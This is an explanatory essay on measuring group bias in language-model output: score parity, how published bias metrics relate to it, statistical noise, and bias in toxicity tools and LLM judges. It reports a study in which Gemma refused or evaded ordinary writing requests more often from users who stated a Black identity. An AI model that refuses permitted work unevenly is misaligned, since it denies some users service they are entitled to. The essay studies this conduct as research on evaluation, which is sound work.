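Only a writer who ignores the facts and tosses a coin passes both tests. Requiring only approximate parity helps little, because the two gaps always add up to the larger of |1 − 2m| and |1 − 2f|, where m and f are the error rates. If either error rate is 5 per cent or less, the gaps add up to at least 0.9. For both gaps to be at most 0.1, m and f must both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

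When the mention gap is zero, the error rates m and f add up to 1, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows here. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 50 per cent or more. The writer who never mentions gender makes all the errors on women, while the coin-tosser splits them equally between the two groups.

The scores rank the first two writers in opposite orders, and each ranking can be right for some task. Readers expect pronouns in a profile of a scientist, so the first writer is better there. The second writer would be better at summarising job applications for an employer who wants to judge them without knowing the applicants' gender. Leaving out gender would not be a mistake in those summaries, so the error score would be measuring the wrong thing. The evaluator has to decide what the text ought to mention before choosing between the scores.

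The error gap subtracts one kind of mistake from another, because only texts with A = 1 can miss a mention and only texts with A = 0 can contain a wrong one. In the loan example, the bank can make both kinds of mistake, refusing someone who would repay and lending to someone who would not, with both men and women. Another fairness rule, usually called equalized odds, compares each kind of mistake separately across the groups, which is impossible for mentions.

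The two kinds of error may do different amounts of harm. Few readers would object if a profile missed a mention of a chemist's gender by using only her surname, but calling a male chemist "she" misstates his gender. Similarly, leaving out that someone is Muslim is different from stating that a Christian is Muslim. If m and f are both 0.2, the error gap is zero, and a reader who sees only the gap would learn nothing about either problem. Another system with m = 0.05 and f = 0.01 makes fewer mistakes of both kinds but has a larger gap of 0.04.

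Giving the mistakes different weights does not solve this. If an evaluator treats a wrong mention as four times as bad as a missed one, and scores them 1 and 0.25, the gap becomes |0.25m − f|, which is zero when m = 4f. A system that uses female words in 5 per cent of the other profiles would have to leave them out of 20 per cent of the women's profiles to pass. It is better to report m and f separately, alongside the gap.

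Even m combines two errors, avoiding gender in a woman's profile and calling her "he", because a detector of female words gives the same result for both. Sicilia and Alikhani partly separate them by also running the test with male gender as the attribute and a list of male words. Calling a woman "he" is then a missed mention in the female test and a wrong mention in the male test, while avoiding gender is an error only in the female test. A writer who called every woman "he" and everyone else "she" would have the same two gaps in the female test as the perfect writer, 1 and 0, but m and f would both be 1 instead of 0.

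### When the score depends on the group

There is a good reason for the error score to depend on the subject's gender, but the definition of score parity can be abused because it does not require a good reason for such a dependence.

In the ten invented profiles, women had an average agency score of 0.4 and the others had 0.6. An evaluator could multiply the agency score by 2/3 when A = 0 and leave it unchanged when A = 1. Both averages would then be 0.4, even though the text of the profiles had not changed. An evaluator can close any gap this way by multiplying the higher group's scores by the ratio of the lower average to the higher one, and all the scores stay between 0 and 1.

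A scoring function can just as easily make every system fail. The rule s(D, A) = A ignores the text and gives 1 to every profile of a woman and 0 to every other profile, so the gap is 1 for any system, even one that writes the same words about everybody. An attribute-blind score can't do this, because it gives identical texts identical scores. A system whose texts have the same distribution in both groups therefore always has a gap of zero.

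A score that depends on the attribute therefore needs a justification that doesn't refer to the gap between groups. The error score has one when the text ought to mention gender, because "she" is correct for some people and incorrect for others, whatever the averages are. The factor of 2/3 has no such justification, since its only merit is that it makes two numbers equal.

Some proposals would be harder to judge. The guidelines of Sheng and colleagues include a sentence about someone who was "aggressive in defending her policies" as an example of language that many people would take as a compliment and many others as a criticism. An evaluator might argue that readers judge aggression more harshly in women than in men, so a regard score should depend on the subject's gender. That could be true, but Sheng and colleagues' labels would probably not show it, because the researchers replaced the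 names of the groups with XYZ before anyone labelled the sentences. To support the argument, the evaluator could ask people to rate the same sentences with only the gender changed, and use the difference in ratings to set the adjustment. The evaluator would have to do this before anyone looked at the system's own scores, because afterwards one can always find an adjustment that closes the gap.

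## How do the gaps reported in bias studies relate to score parity?

Researchers measured bias in generated text for years before anyone defined score parity, and they have kept inventing measures since. They report their results as gaps, ratios, distances and indexes. How a result relates to the parity gap depends on which score the researchers used, where the group appeared, whether they matched the prompts, and how they summarised the scores.

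Score parity specifies only two of these choices. The group must appear in the context, and the summary must be the absolute difference between two averages.

### Captions, encyclopedia sentences and decoding settings

Sicilia and Alikhani present score parity as a model of evaluations that others had already run, including a test of image captions. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) gave captioning systems photographs of people and counted how often the caption got the person's gender wrong. They treated a photograph as showing a woman if at least one of its human-written captions contained "woman" and none contained "man". They did not match the photographs of women with those of men. The table gives the outcomes, in per cent, for a standard system and for Equalizer, which they trained to judge gender from the person rather than the surroundings.

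| System | Photographs of | Correct gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Women | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Standard | Men | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equalizer | Women | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 |
| Equalizer | Men | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

If a caption scores 1 for naming the wrong gender and 0 otherwise, the difference between the two groups' error rates is a parity gap. This gap is 0.30 for the standard system and 0.08 for Equalizer.

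Equalizer's improvement would look much smaller under the error score that Sicilia and Alikhani proposed. With female gender as the attribute, that score also counts a neutral word as an error in a photograph of a woman. The standard system's error rates are 53.7 per cent for women and 4.2 per cent for men, and Equalizer's are 42.6 and 4.6 per cent. The gap falls only from 0.49 to 0.38, because Equalizer avoids many wrong guesses by writing "person", which this score counts as an error for women. Burns and colleagues wanted a system to do that when gender isn't obvious, so they didn't count it as an error.

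They also compared all three outcomes at once, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The divergence fell from 0.121 to 0.018. A divergence of zero would imply score parity for every score that depends only on these three outcomes.

Another of their measures compared the ratio of captions about women to captions about men with the ratio in the human captions. The ratios can match even when the error rates differ. Suppose 25 of 100 photographs show women and the rest show men, and a system calls five of the women men and five of the men women. The ratio is still correct, but the error rate is 20 per cent for women and about 7 per cent for men.

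In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia as prompts, such as "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye", and collected completions from several language models of the time. They used VADER to classify the texts as positive, neutral or negative. It classified 6.9 per cent of the texts about men as negative, and 4.7 per cent of those about women. This 2.2-point difference is also a parity gap, though the score is whether a text is negative rather than how positive or negative it is.

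The profession prompts in BOLD name an occupation but not a gender, so any gendered words come from the model. Of GPT-2's 4,153 completions about science and technology, 127 contained more male words than female ones, and 17 contained more female words. This ratio of about 7.5 to 1 has no corresponding parity gap, because the group appears in the output and not in the context. One could treat the profession as the attribute and require the same share of female texts for every profession, but a system that wrote "he" in every text would pass, because its share would be zero for all of them.

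Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, kept the models fixed and changed how they pick each token. Sicilia and Alikhani cite this work, together with a 2022 paper by Das and Balke, for measuring toxicity and sentiment, although the Dhamala paper's two scores are sentiment and regard. Raising the temperature, one of the settings, gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. In GPT-2, this narrowed the gender gap in negative regard from 11.0 percentage points to 4.8. The gap shrank because the share of negative texts rose for both groups, but rose more for women (from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent) than for men (from 26.6 to 32.9 per cent).

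Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. GPT-2's text favored Christians over Muslims when p was below about 0.65, and the reverse when p was above it. GPT-2 is long out of date, but a parity gap still depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, so a difference between the gaps of two models tested with different settings may reflect only the settings.

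### Averages, shares, ratios and distances

The same scores can give very different results depending on how a study summarizes them. Suppose four texts about women have toxicity scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, and four other texts have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Both groups have a mean of 0.2, but a quarter of the texts about women score above 0.5, compared with none of the others.

| Summary | Women | Others | Difference |
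|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share above 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Share above 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

The averages are equal, so the parity gap is zero and the ratio of the averages is 1. Women get more texts counted as toxic with a threshold of 0.5, and fewer with a threshold of 0.2. Studies use different thresholds. Dhamala and colleagues counted a text in BOLD as negative if its VADER score was −0.5 or lower, while the decoding study used −0.25.

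The right threshold depends on the harm. If one extremely abusive text is worse than several slightly rude ones, the share of scores above 0.5 is more informative than the average, because a single score of 0.8 adds as much to the average as eight scores of 0.1.

The Wasserstein-1 distance summarizes the gap without a threshold. It is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the example, the smallest total movement comes from moving two of the women's zeros up by 0.1, the third up by 0.3, and the 0.8 down by 0.5. These moves add up to 1.0 across four scores, so the distance is 1.0/4 = 0.25.

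Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, applied this distance to sentiment, because developers may not know in advance which threshold a user will choose. The distance is also the difference between the groups' shares above a threshold t, averaged over all thresholds:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |P(s > t | A = 0) − P(s > t | A = 1)| dt

The difference between the groups' averages has almost the same form, since the average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the share of texts above t, averaged over t:

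E[s | A = 0] − E[s | A = 1] = ∫₀¹ [P(s > t | A = 0) − P(s > t | A = 1)] dt

Without the absolute value inside the integral, positive and negative differences offset each other. In the example, thresholds below 0.3 contribute 0.125 in one direction and thresholds between 0.3 and 0.8 contribute 0.125 in the other, so the total is zero. With the absolute value, the two contributions add up to 0.25. The parity gap therefore never exceeds the Wasserstein-1 distance, and it equals that distance when the order of the groups doesn't reverse at any threshold.

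Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 an opening about a friend who was either a baker or an accountant and collected 1,000 continuations for each occupation. The distance between the two sets of sentiment scores was 0.13, so their averages differed by at most 0.13.

Their group measure can understate the parity gap because it compares each group with the whole evaluation set, which includes the group itself. For gender, they used 17 female and 17 male names, so each group is half of the set, and its distance from the whole set is half its distance from the other group. A reported value of 0.05 would therefore allow a parity gap of up to 0.10.

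Ratios and differences give the same result for perfect equality, as long as neither average is zero, but they can rank inequalities differently. In BOLD, the share of toxic texts was 0.297 per cent for African Americans and 0.077 per cent for Asian Americans, a ratio of 3.9 but a difference of only 0.22 percentage points. The shares with negative sentiment were 8.2 and 4.9 per cent, a ratio of 1.7 and a difference of 3.2 points. The toxicity result is more than twice as bad by ratio, but the sentiment result is about 15 times as bad by difference. The difference is the better guide to how many more toxic or negative texts a group receives.

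### Matched and unmatched prompts

Prompts taken from real documents reflect the mix of topics in those documents. Suppose a system's texts have an average toxicity of 0.05 when they are about science and 0.35 when they are about crime, for both groups. For one group, 80 per cent of the prompts concern science and 20 per cent concern crime. For the other group, the proportions are reversed. The groups' averages are then 0.11 and 0.29, which gives a parity gap of 0.18 even though average toxicity on each topic is the same for both groups.

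We can split any such difference into two parts. Write q₀(t) and q₁(t) for the share of each group's contexts that concern topic t, m₀(t) and m₁(t) for the average scores on that topic, and q̄(t) and m̄(t) for the midpoints between the two groups. Then

E[s | A = 1] − E[s | A = 0] = Σ [q₁(t) − q₀(t)] × m̄(t) + Σ q̄(t) × [m₁(t) − m₀(t)]

The first sum comes from the mix of topics, and the second comes from different treatment within a topic. In the example, the first sum is 0.18 and the second is zero. Matched prompts remove the first sum because every prompt about one group has a counterpart about the other.

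BOLD has no such matched prompts. Dhamala and colleagues used only actors for the gender prompts so that occupation would not differ between men and women, but other differences may still matter. The original Wikipedia sentences showed positive regard in 37.8 per cent of cases for men and 31.1 per cent for women. GPT-2's completions of the same openings had a smaller gap, 21.8 against 18.6 per cent. Some of that gap might come from what the openings were about, but unmatched prompts can't show how much.

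The two designs estimate different quantities, so neither is simply better. Score parity is defined over the contexts a system receives, so a representative sample of real requests estimates the parity gap, including any part that comes from differences in topic between groups. A matched test estimates how much changing the group changes the text, on topics the evaluator chose. Whether topics should differ between groups is a separate question.

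Differences on matched prompts can still cancel out in the average, as they did for the chemist and the nurse. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their individual fairness measure. They wrote ten sentence openings for each attribute, computed the Wasserstein-1 distance between the versions of each opening, and then averaged the distances. Since a distance is never negative, a difference in one direction can't offset one in the other. If the average is zero, all versions of a given opening have the same distribution of scores, so the parity gap on those prompts is also zero.

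*Dialect vs Demographics* uses the same prompts for every group and changes only the user. The researchers gave 2,219 BOLD prompts to Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. In some runs the user stated an identity, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

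Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. When only the dialect signalled the group, the estimated difference was 0.6 points. Qwen never refused. Compared with the corresponding White condition, negative regard was 0.005 lower for users who said they were Black but 0.006 higher for users of the dialect. These differences are signed parity gaps with White users as the comparison group. The gap for Black users therefore depends on how their race is signalled.

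The refusal result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, the model mostly evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. Stating a Black identity led to the most evasions (630), but stating a White identity led to the most outright refusals (15). A score that counted only outright refusals would therefore have been highest for White identities instead of Black ones.

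### Comparing texts in pairs

Some newer measures compare individual texts instead of two averages. *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) starts from matched prompts, such as one saying that John is a man working as a counselor and one saying that Jane is a woman in the same job. A model continues each prompt many times. A second model then rewrites John's continuations to be about Jane, so that the name itself can't cause a difference in score.

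B is the average difference between a rewritten John text and an original Jane text, over all possible pairs. V₁ and V₂ are the average differences between two texts from the same set, which show how much the model varies anyway. The final measure is

F = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

A value near 1 means that texts from the two sets differ about as much as texts from the same set.

If we measure the difference between two texts by the absolute difference between their sentiment scores, B is at least as large as the Wasserstein-1 distance, and therefore at least as large as the parity gap. This is because the Wasserstein-1 distance uses the pairing of scores with the smallest average difference, while B averages over all pairings. For the eight toxicity scores above, B is 0.3, V₁ is 0.4, V₂ is about 0.13, and F is about 1.7. F thus reflects a difference in distribution that doesn't appear in the averages.

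It also gives a guarantee in the other direction. The absolute difference between two scores is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. If p(t) and q(t) are the shares of the two sets above t, a pair with one text from each set straddles t with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and pairs within the sets do so with probabilities 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Adding these up over all thresholds gives

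2B − V₁ − V₂ = 2 ∫ [p(t) − q(t)]² dt

The right side is never negative, so B is at least the average of V₁ and V₂, and F can't be below 1 except through sampling error. F equals 1 only if the shares agree at every threshold. The two score distributions are then identical, and the parity gap for that prompt is zero.

But a model with a larger F can have a smaller parity gap, because F divides by the model's own variability. Suppose a very predictable model gives John's texts scores of 0.50 or 0.51, equally often, and Jane's 0.52 or 0.53. The gap is 0.02 and F is 16. If a model's scores instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.1 gives an F of only about 1.1. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in experiments on older models. The larger models, such as LLaMA-13B and InstructGPT, had smaller values of B but larger values of F than the smaller ones.

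The study also measures how few words two texts share. This measure doesn't give individual texts a score, so the result has no matching parity gap. The most frequent phrases for John were about technology, finance and professional ability, while those for Jane were more often about family, hobbies and a kind personality.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare longer answers by their content. Their method, FiSCo, takes two answers and uses a language model to split each into claims and check which of them the other answer supports. The similarity of the two answers is the share of supported claims, counted in both directions. FiSCo then tests whether answers for different groups are less similar than answers for the same group.

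To check FiSCo, Xu and colleagues wrote 82 questions and generated answers for personas that really were different. In one case, the woman had just left university with excellent results and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience. FiSCo matched the intended label, same persona or different persona, in 70 per cent of comparisons, compared with 51 per cent for toxicity scores and 50 per cent for regard scores.

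This shows that toxicity and regard scores miss differences in content, but not that they measure toxicity and regard incorrectly. Career advice for a graduate ought to differ from advice for someone with ten years' experience, and both can be polite. FiSCo also does not establish what a parity test on toxicity would find. If a system gave men and women the same advice but added insults for the women, the claims in the two sets of responses could fully support each other even though the toxicity gap was large.

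### Indexes for several groups or labels

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, combine seven measures into one number and cover eleven sets of pronouns, from "he" and "she" to newer ones such as "xe". For sentiment and toxicity, they made eleven versions of each of 200 sentence openings, changing only the pronoun. For each opening, they calculate the average distance of the eleven scores from their mean. They then average these distances over all the openings and subtract the result from 1.

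A result of exactly 1 implies that all parity gaps on these prompts are zero, but a result close to 1 can occur even when one pronoun has a large gap. Suppose a system's texts have a toxicity of 0.1 for ten of the pronouns and 0.4 for "xe". The mean is 0.127 and the average distance from it is 0.05, so the result is 0.95. The parity gap between "xe" and the rest is 0.3, six times the average distance, because the average combines one large deviation with ten small ones.

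Another part of the index compares accuracy on mathematics problems across the pronouns. Shan and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the accuracies by their mean and report 1/(1 + the result). If a weak model solves 1 per cent of the problems with one pronoun and 3 per cent with another, it scores 0.67. A strong model with 91 and 93 per cent scores 0.99, although the parity gap is 0.02 for both. The average accuracies in this example, 2 and 92 per cent, match those of GPT-2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the 22 models they tested.

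Two other parts give the model openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and count which pronouns it uses next. As with the professions in BOLD, gender appears in the output, so score parity doesn't apply. A perfect result would require the model to use the different pronouns equally often, which concerns representation rather than equal treatment of people in the context.

Averaging over labels can also hide the size and direction of each label's gap. In their 2026 study of differential privacy (a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single record), Tenorio and colleagues computed the gender gap for positive, neutral and negative regard, then averaged the absolute values. For Gemma-3-1B on BOLD, the gaps were −8.05, +6.40 and +1.64 percentage points, and the average was 5.36.

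That average is always two thirds of the largest gap, because the three shares add up to 100 per cent for each gender. The signed gaps therefore add up to zero, and the largest is equal in size to the other two combined. The largest gap, 8.05 points, is also the total variation distance between the label distributions for men and women, so if each label is given a score between 0 and 1, the parity gap can be at most 0.0805.

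Which model had the smaller gap depended on the prompts. On BOLD, VaultGemma, the model trained with differential privacy, had a far smaller average gender gap in regard than Gemma-3-1B. But on HolisticBias, whose prompts are built from sentence templates, VaultGemma's gap was 2.35 points and Gemma-3-1B's was 0.90.

The table sets out the four choices for each measure and its relation to the parity gap.

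| Study | Score | Where the group appears | Matched prompts? | Summary | Relation to the parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Wrong gender in caption | Photograph | No | Difference between error rates | Equal to it |
| Dhamala and colleagues (BOLD), gender | Negative sentiment | Prompt | No | Difference between shares | Equal to it, for a yes-or-no score |
| Dhamala and colleagues (BOLD), professions | Gendered words | Output | No | Ratio of male to female texts | Not comparable |
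| Dhamala and colleagues (decoding) | Negative sentiment or regard | Prompt | Partly | Difference between shares | Equal to it, for a yes-or-no score |
| Huang and colleagues | Sentiment | Prompt | Yes | Average Wasserstein-1 distance | Zero implies a zero gap |
| Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues | Sentiment | Prompt | Yes | F | 1 implies a zero gap |
| Xu and colleagues | Shared claims | Prompt | Yes | Similarity between and within groups | Either can show a difference without the other |
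| Shan and colleagues | Sentiment or toxicity | Prompt | Yes | 1 minus average deviation | 1 implies a zero gap |
| Tenorio and colleagues | Regard label | Prompt | Depends on the prompt set | Average of three absolute gaps | Two thirds of the largest gap |
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | Refusal or negative regard | User's statement or dialect | Yes | Signed difference from White users | Equal in size, with one named comparison group |

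Where the table says that a perfect result implies a zero gap, the gap can also be zero when the result is not perfect. For example, the eight toxicity scores have a gap of zero but a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.25 and an F of 1.7.

### How much of a gap is chance?

An evaluator sees a limited number of texts, so some gap appears even if the system treats the groups identically. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the evaluator collects 100 independent texts per group. The standard error of the difference between the averages, which is its typical random variation, is

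√(0.2²/100 + 0.2²/100) ≈ 0.028

If the true gap is zero, the signed difference averages to zero over many repetitions of the evaluation, but the absolute difference averages above zero because it is never negative. With a standard error of 0.028, the expected absolute difference is 0.028 × √(2/π), or about 0.023, and about one evaluation in twenty would show a gap above 0.055. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 3,200 texts per group.

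Measures that average many absolute values have the same problem. Shan and colleagues score one continuation for each version of an opening. With the same standard deviation within each opening, a model that ignored the pronoun would have an average deviation of about 0.15, and would get 0.85 instead of 1. A model with less varied output would get a higher result without being fairer. The Wasserstein-1 distance is also biased upward. It can't be smaller than the observed difference in averages, so its expected value in the example is at least 0.023.

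These calculations assume that the texts are independent, but texts generated from the same prompt are not. If a prompt mentions a murder, all its continuations will tend to be grim. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from the prompts and half from the system's random choice of tokens. With ten prompts per group and ten texts from each, the evaluator still has 100 texts per group, but the standard error is 0.066 instead of 0.028. Collecting a million texts from each prompt would only reduce it to 0.063, while adding more prompts would reduce it much further.

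Matching prompts can also help. If each prompt shifts both groups' scores by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the difference, and the standard error for ten matched prompts with ten texts per version is 0.02. This is a good reason to match prompts even when topics aren't a concern, but matching doesn't make ten prompts representative. Huang and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences from every prompt, which gives precise results for their ten openings, but they acknowledge that such templates can't provide a comprehensive evaluation.

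*Dialect vs Demographics* accounts for differences in prompt difficulty by giving each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model. But each dialect appears in only one instruction, attached to all 2,219 prompts. The estimates are precise for those instructions, but a different sentence in Singlish might have had a different effect.

The pairs of answers that FiSCo compares are not independent either. Ten answers per group yield 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them. Each answer appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual answer affects 19 similarities. Xu and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which treats the pairs as independent observations, so its p-values may be wrong. An evaluator could instead shuffle the answers' group labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

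A correct significance test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 5 per cent of prompts even for a system with no group differences. Among the models that Xu and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B had significant gender differences on 32 per cent of the prompts and Claude 3 Sonnet on 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

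## What if the scorer itself favours a group?

Collecting more texts makes a measured gap more precise, but it doesn't correct for a scorer that makes different mistakes about different groups. So far, s has stood for both the quality an evaluator wants to equalise and the number a tool returns. From here on, s is the score a text deserves, such as its toxicity as careful readers would judge it, and ŝ is the tool's output. The tool's error on a text is e = ŝ − s.

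Since ŝ = s + e, the average of ŝ within a group is the average of s plus the average of e. Subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives

E[ŝ | A = 1] − E[ŝ | A = 0] = (E[s | A = 1] − E[s | A = 0]) + (E[e | A = 1] − E[e | A = 0])

The observed signed gap is the true signed gap plus the difference between the scorer's average errors for the two groups. A classifier that rates every text 0.1 too high leaves the gap unchanged, because the errors cancel.

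Suppose instead that a toxicity classifier adds 0.08 to the score of any text that names a religion. A system's texts have a true average toxicity of 0.05, whether or not they are about Muslims. The system names a religion in 90 per cent of its texts about Muslims and in 15 per cent of the others, so the classifier overstates their toxicity by an average of 0.072 and 0.012 respectively. The evaluator therefore measures a gap of 0.06 where none exists. If the developers then got the system to name a religion in only half of its texts about Muslims, the measured gap would fall to 0.028, although the texts would be no less toxic.

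Scorer error can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true averages are 0.20 for texts about Muslims and 0.12 for the rest, but the classifier recognises swearing much better than insinuation. If most hostility towards Muslims is insinuation, the classifier might score those texts 0.10 too low on average and the others only 0.02 too low. Both groups would then average 0.10, and the system would satisfy score parity.

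### When two toxicity tools disagree

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, tested how much a bias result depends on choices like these. They summarised each comparison as a ratio:

Ratio = (average score of group 1's texts) / (average score of group 2's texts)

With women as group 1 and men as group 2, a toxicity ratio above 1 means that the tool rated the texts about women as more toxic. Akyürek and colleagues used the Wikipedia openings from BOLD as prompts, along with a set of templates by Debora Nozza and colleagues, such as "The woman is the most". They collected 20 completions per prompt from GPT-2 and five from GPT-3. They scored each prompt together with its completion because scorers often handle partial sentences badly. The scored text therefore usually included the words identifying the group, so if those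 words affect a tool's scores, they would have affected almost every score.

The table gives the ratios for GPT-3 at a temperature of 1.0, with ten new tokens per completion.

| Prompts | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective API) | Sentiment (VADER) | Sentiment (DistilBERT) | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Nozza and colleagues | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.99 |

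On BOLD, Detoxify's average toxicity score was 83 per cent higher for women than for men, while the Perspective API's was 15 per cent lower. The same reversal appeared at the three other combinations of temperature and length tested. On the templates, both tools gave women the higher toxicity scores, so neither tool simply scores women as more toxic in general.

Both tools scored the same texts, and the true ratio for those texts can't be both above and below 1. If the tools are meant to measure the same thing, at least one of them gave the wrong direction. The size of the error is harder to judge because Akyürek and colleagues report the ratios without the averages used to calculate them.

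They found a similar reversal for sentiment in GPT-2's completions of BOLD prompts, where VADER gave a ratio of 1.03 and the DistilBERT model gave 0.94. This evidence is weaker because the 0.94 may not measure sentiment. They describe the DistilBERT model as a sentiment classifier trained on SQuAD, but SQuAD is a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and their link leads to a question-answering model.

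Tools can also disagree because they measure different concepts. As GPT-2's completions grew from 10 to 50 tokens, the toxicity ratio on BOLD rose from 1.07 to 1.43, while the sentiment ratio hardly moved. Both results could be correct, because a text can become more abusive without becoming less cheerful overall. An evaluator then has to decide which quality matters, whereas if two toxicity tools disagree, the evaluator has to find out which one is wrong.

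Some cases involve both problems. Detoxify gave a score of 0.98 to a GPT-2 sentence in which a bride is raped, and 0.88 to one that starts with "the ladies" and then calls a man a fool. Readers might well find both sentences disturbing or rude, but neither insults the women it mentions. Detoxify may be measuring toxic language correctly, but an evaluator who wants to measure hostility towards women needs a different score.

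Akyürek and colleagues also reversed or shrank several differences without changing the scorer. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 made GPT-2's ten-token completions more toxic for men than for women. The toxicity ratio of Sikhism to Hinduism fell from 18 with ten new tokens to 3.8 with forty. The ratio of Hispanic and Latino Americans to European Americans was 1.32 when they kept only the most toxic of the 20 completions per prompt, and 1.05 when they kept the ten most toxic. These changes altered the texts or the selection of texts, so the different results are not evidence of scorer error.

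### Testing scorers on matched sentences

If two sentences should get the same score, any difference the tool reports is its own error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, applied this idea to the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 template sentences about people's emotions. The versions of a sentence differ only in a name or a phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter", and every group appears equally often with every emotion.

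The sentiment scorer rated the female versions about 0.04 higher than the male ones, and European American names about 0.03 higher than African American names. For regard, both differences were about 0.02. The Perspective API's toxicity scores showed no reliable difference by gender or race. If the regard scorer made the same errors on a system's own texts, a 0.02 gap between women and men could come entirely from the scorer.

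The largest differences were in gender polarity, which measures how strongly a text's words are associated with women or men. Such a measure should change when "son" becomes "daughter", yet Zhang and colleagues call the difference the strongest bias of the four. For Winogender, another set of matched sentences, they instead take the large differences as confirmation that the tool detected the pronouns, which makes more sense for both sets.

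The good result for toxicity applies only to the kinds of words in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues also scored the 1,508 sentence pairs of CrowS-Pairs, which cover nine kinds of group. The average toxicity difference was 0.021 and not statistically significant, but for pairs about physical appearance it was 0.236. Words like "overweight" and "obese" raised the Perspective API's score, while words for thin people didn't. For pairs about wealth, the stereotyped version's VADER sentiment was 0.43 lower on average, mainly because "poor" is negative in VADER's word list.

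Some of these differences may be justified. An insult aimed at fat people can be more demeaning than the same sentence about thin people, because only the first repeats a common prejudice. If the true gap in such pairs is not zero, the test exaggerates the tool's error. The problem is worse in datasets without matched sentences. In StereoSet, sentences about religion had an average toxicity of 0.242, against 0.148 for sentences about professions. Zhang and colleagues blame the Perspective API, but the people who wrote the sentences may have written harsher ones about religion.

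*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HolisticBias prompts, reports a clearer case of error. The researchers ran the prompts through a classifier that detects offensive messages in conversations. It tended to rate plain "I'm" statements as very likely offensive when the speaker said they were gay or had a limb difference, even though these statements insult no one.

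Scorers of quality have similar problems. Evaluators often score a machine translation or summary by how closely it matches a reference text written by a person. Older measures count shared words, while newer ones use a language model to compare meanings. *BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) tested five measures of each kind. In one example, the reference says that a carpenter made a desk for a clerk because the clerk needed one. Two candidate texts replace the second "clerk" with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, so the candidates should score the same, but BERTScore gave the text with "she" 70 out of 100 and the text with "he" 39.

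Across 396 pairs of this kind, the average absolute difference was between 7 and 21 points for the newer measures and below 1.3 for the older ones. Points are measured on a scale from the lowest to the highest score each measure gave on these sentences, not in raw scores. A diagram of one comparison suggests a cause. The language model inside MoverScore, another of the newer measures, matched "she" to "nurse" in the reference, but matched "he" to "the".

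A scorer's bias affects the parity gap differently depending on which jobs the texts are about. In the version of BERTScore that gave the 7-point figure, the candidate that fitted the stereotype scored 4.4 points higher on average. If that advantage were the same for every job, it would cancel out in a set of profiles split equally between stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. On a website that profiles only engineers, it would lower every woman's score relative to a man's. A scorer that shows no gap on a balanced test can therefore still create one for a particular system.

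Sun and colleagues reduced the differences by inserting small trainable layers, called adapters, into the language models. They trained the adapters to give the male and female versions of a sentence the same score while otherwise imitating the original measure. For one version of BERTScore, this roughly halved the average gender difference, from 8.7 to 4.2 points, and barely changed the correlation with human ratings of translations (from 0.796 to 0.794). *BERTScore is Unfair* reports this correction only for gender.

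### Language model judges and reward models

Many evaluators now ask a language model to grade texts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested such judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were often biased. *BiasScope* (2026) lists social biases to look for, such as higher scores for answers that assume nursing suits women better than men, or lower scores for answers that mention certain names. The list does not include the size of these biases.

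A judge can also create a gap without reacting to the group. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that give higher scores to longer answers and to answers with references, even irrelevant or invented ones. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests for the bias towards references by adding plausible academic citations to an answer without changing its content. If a system cites more papers in its profiles of men, a judge with this bias will rate those profiles too highly. Replacing "he" with "she" in one of them wouldn't reveal the problem, because the citations would still be there.

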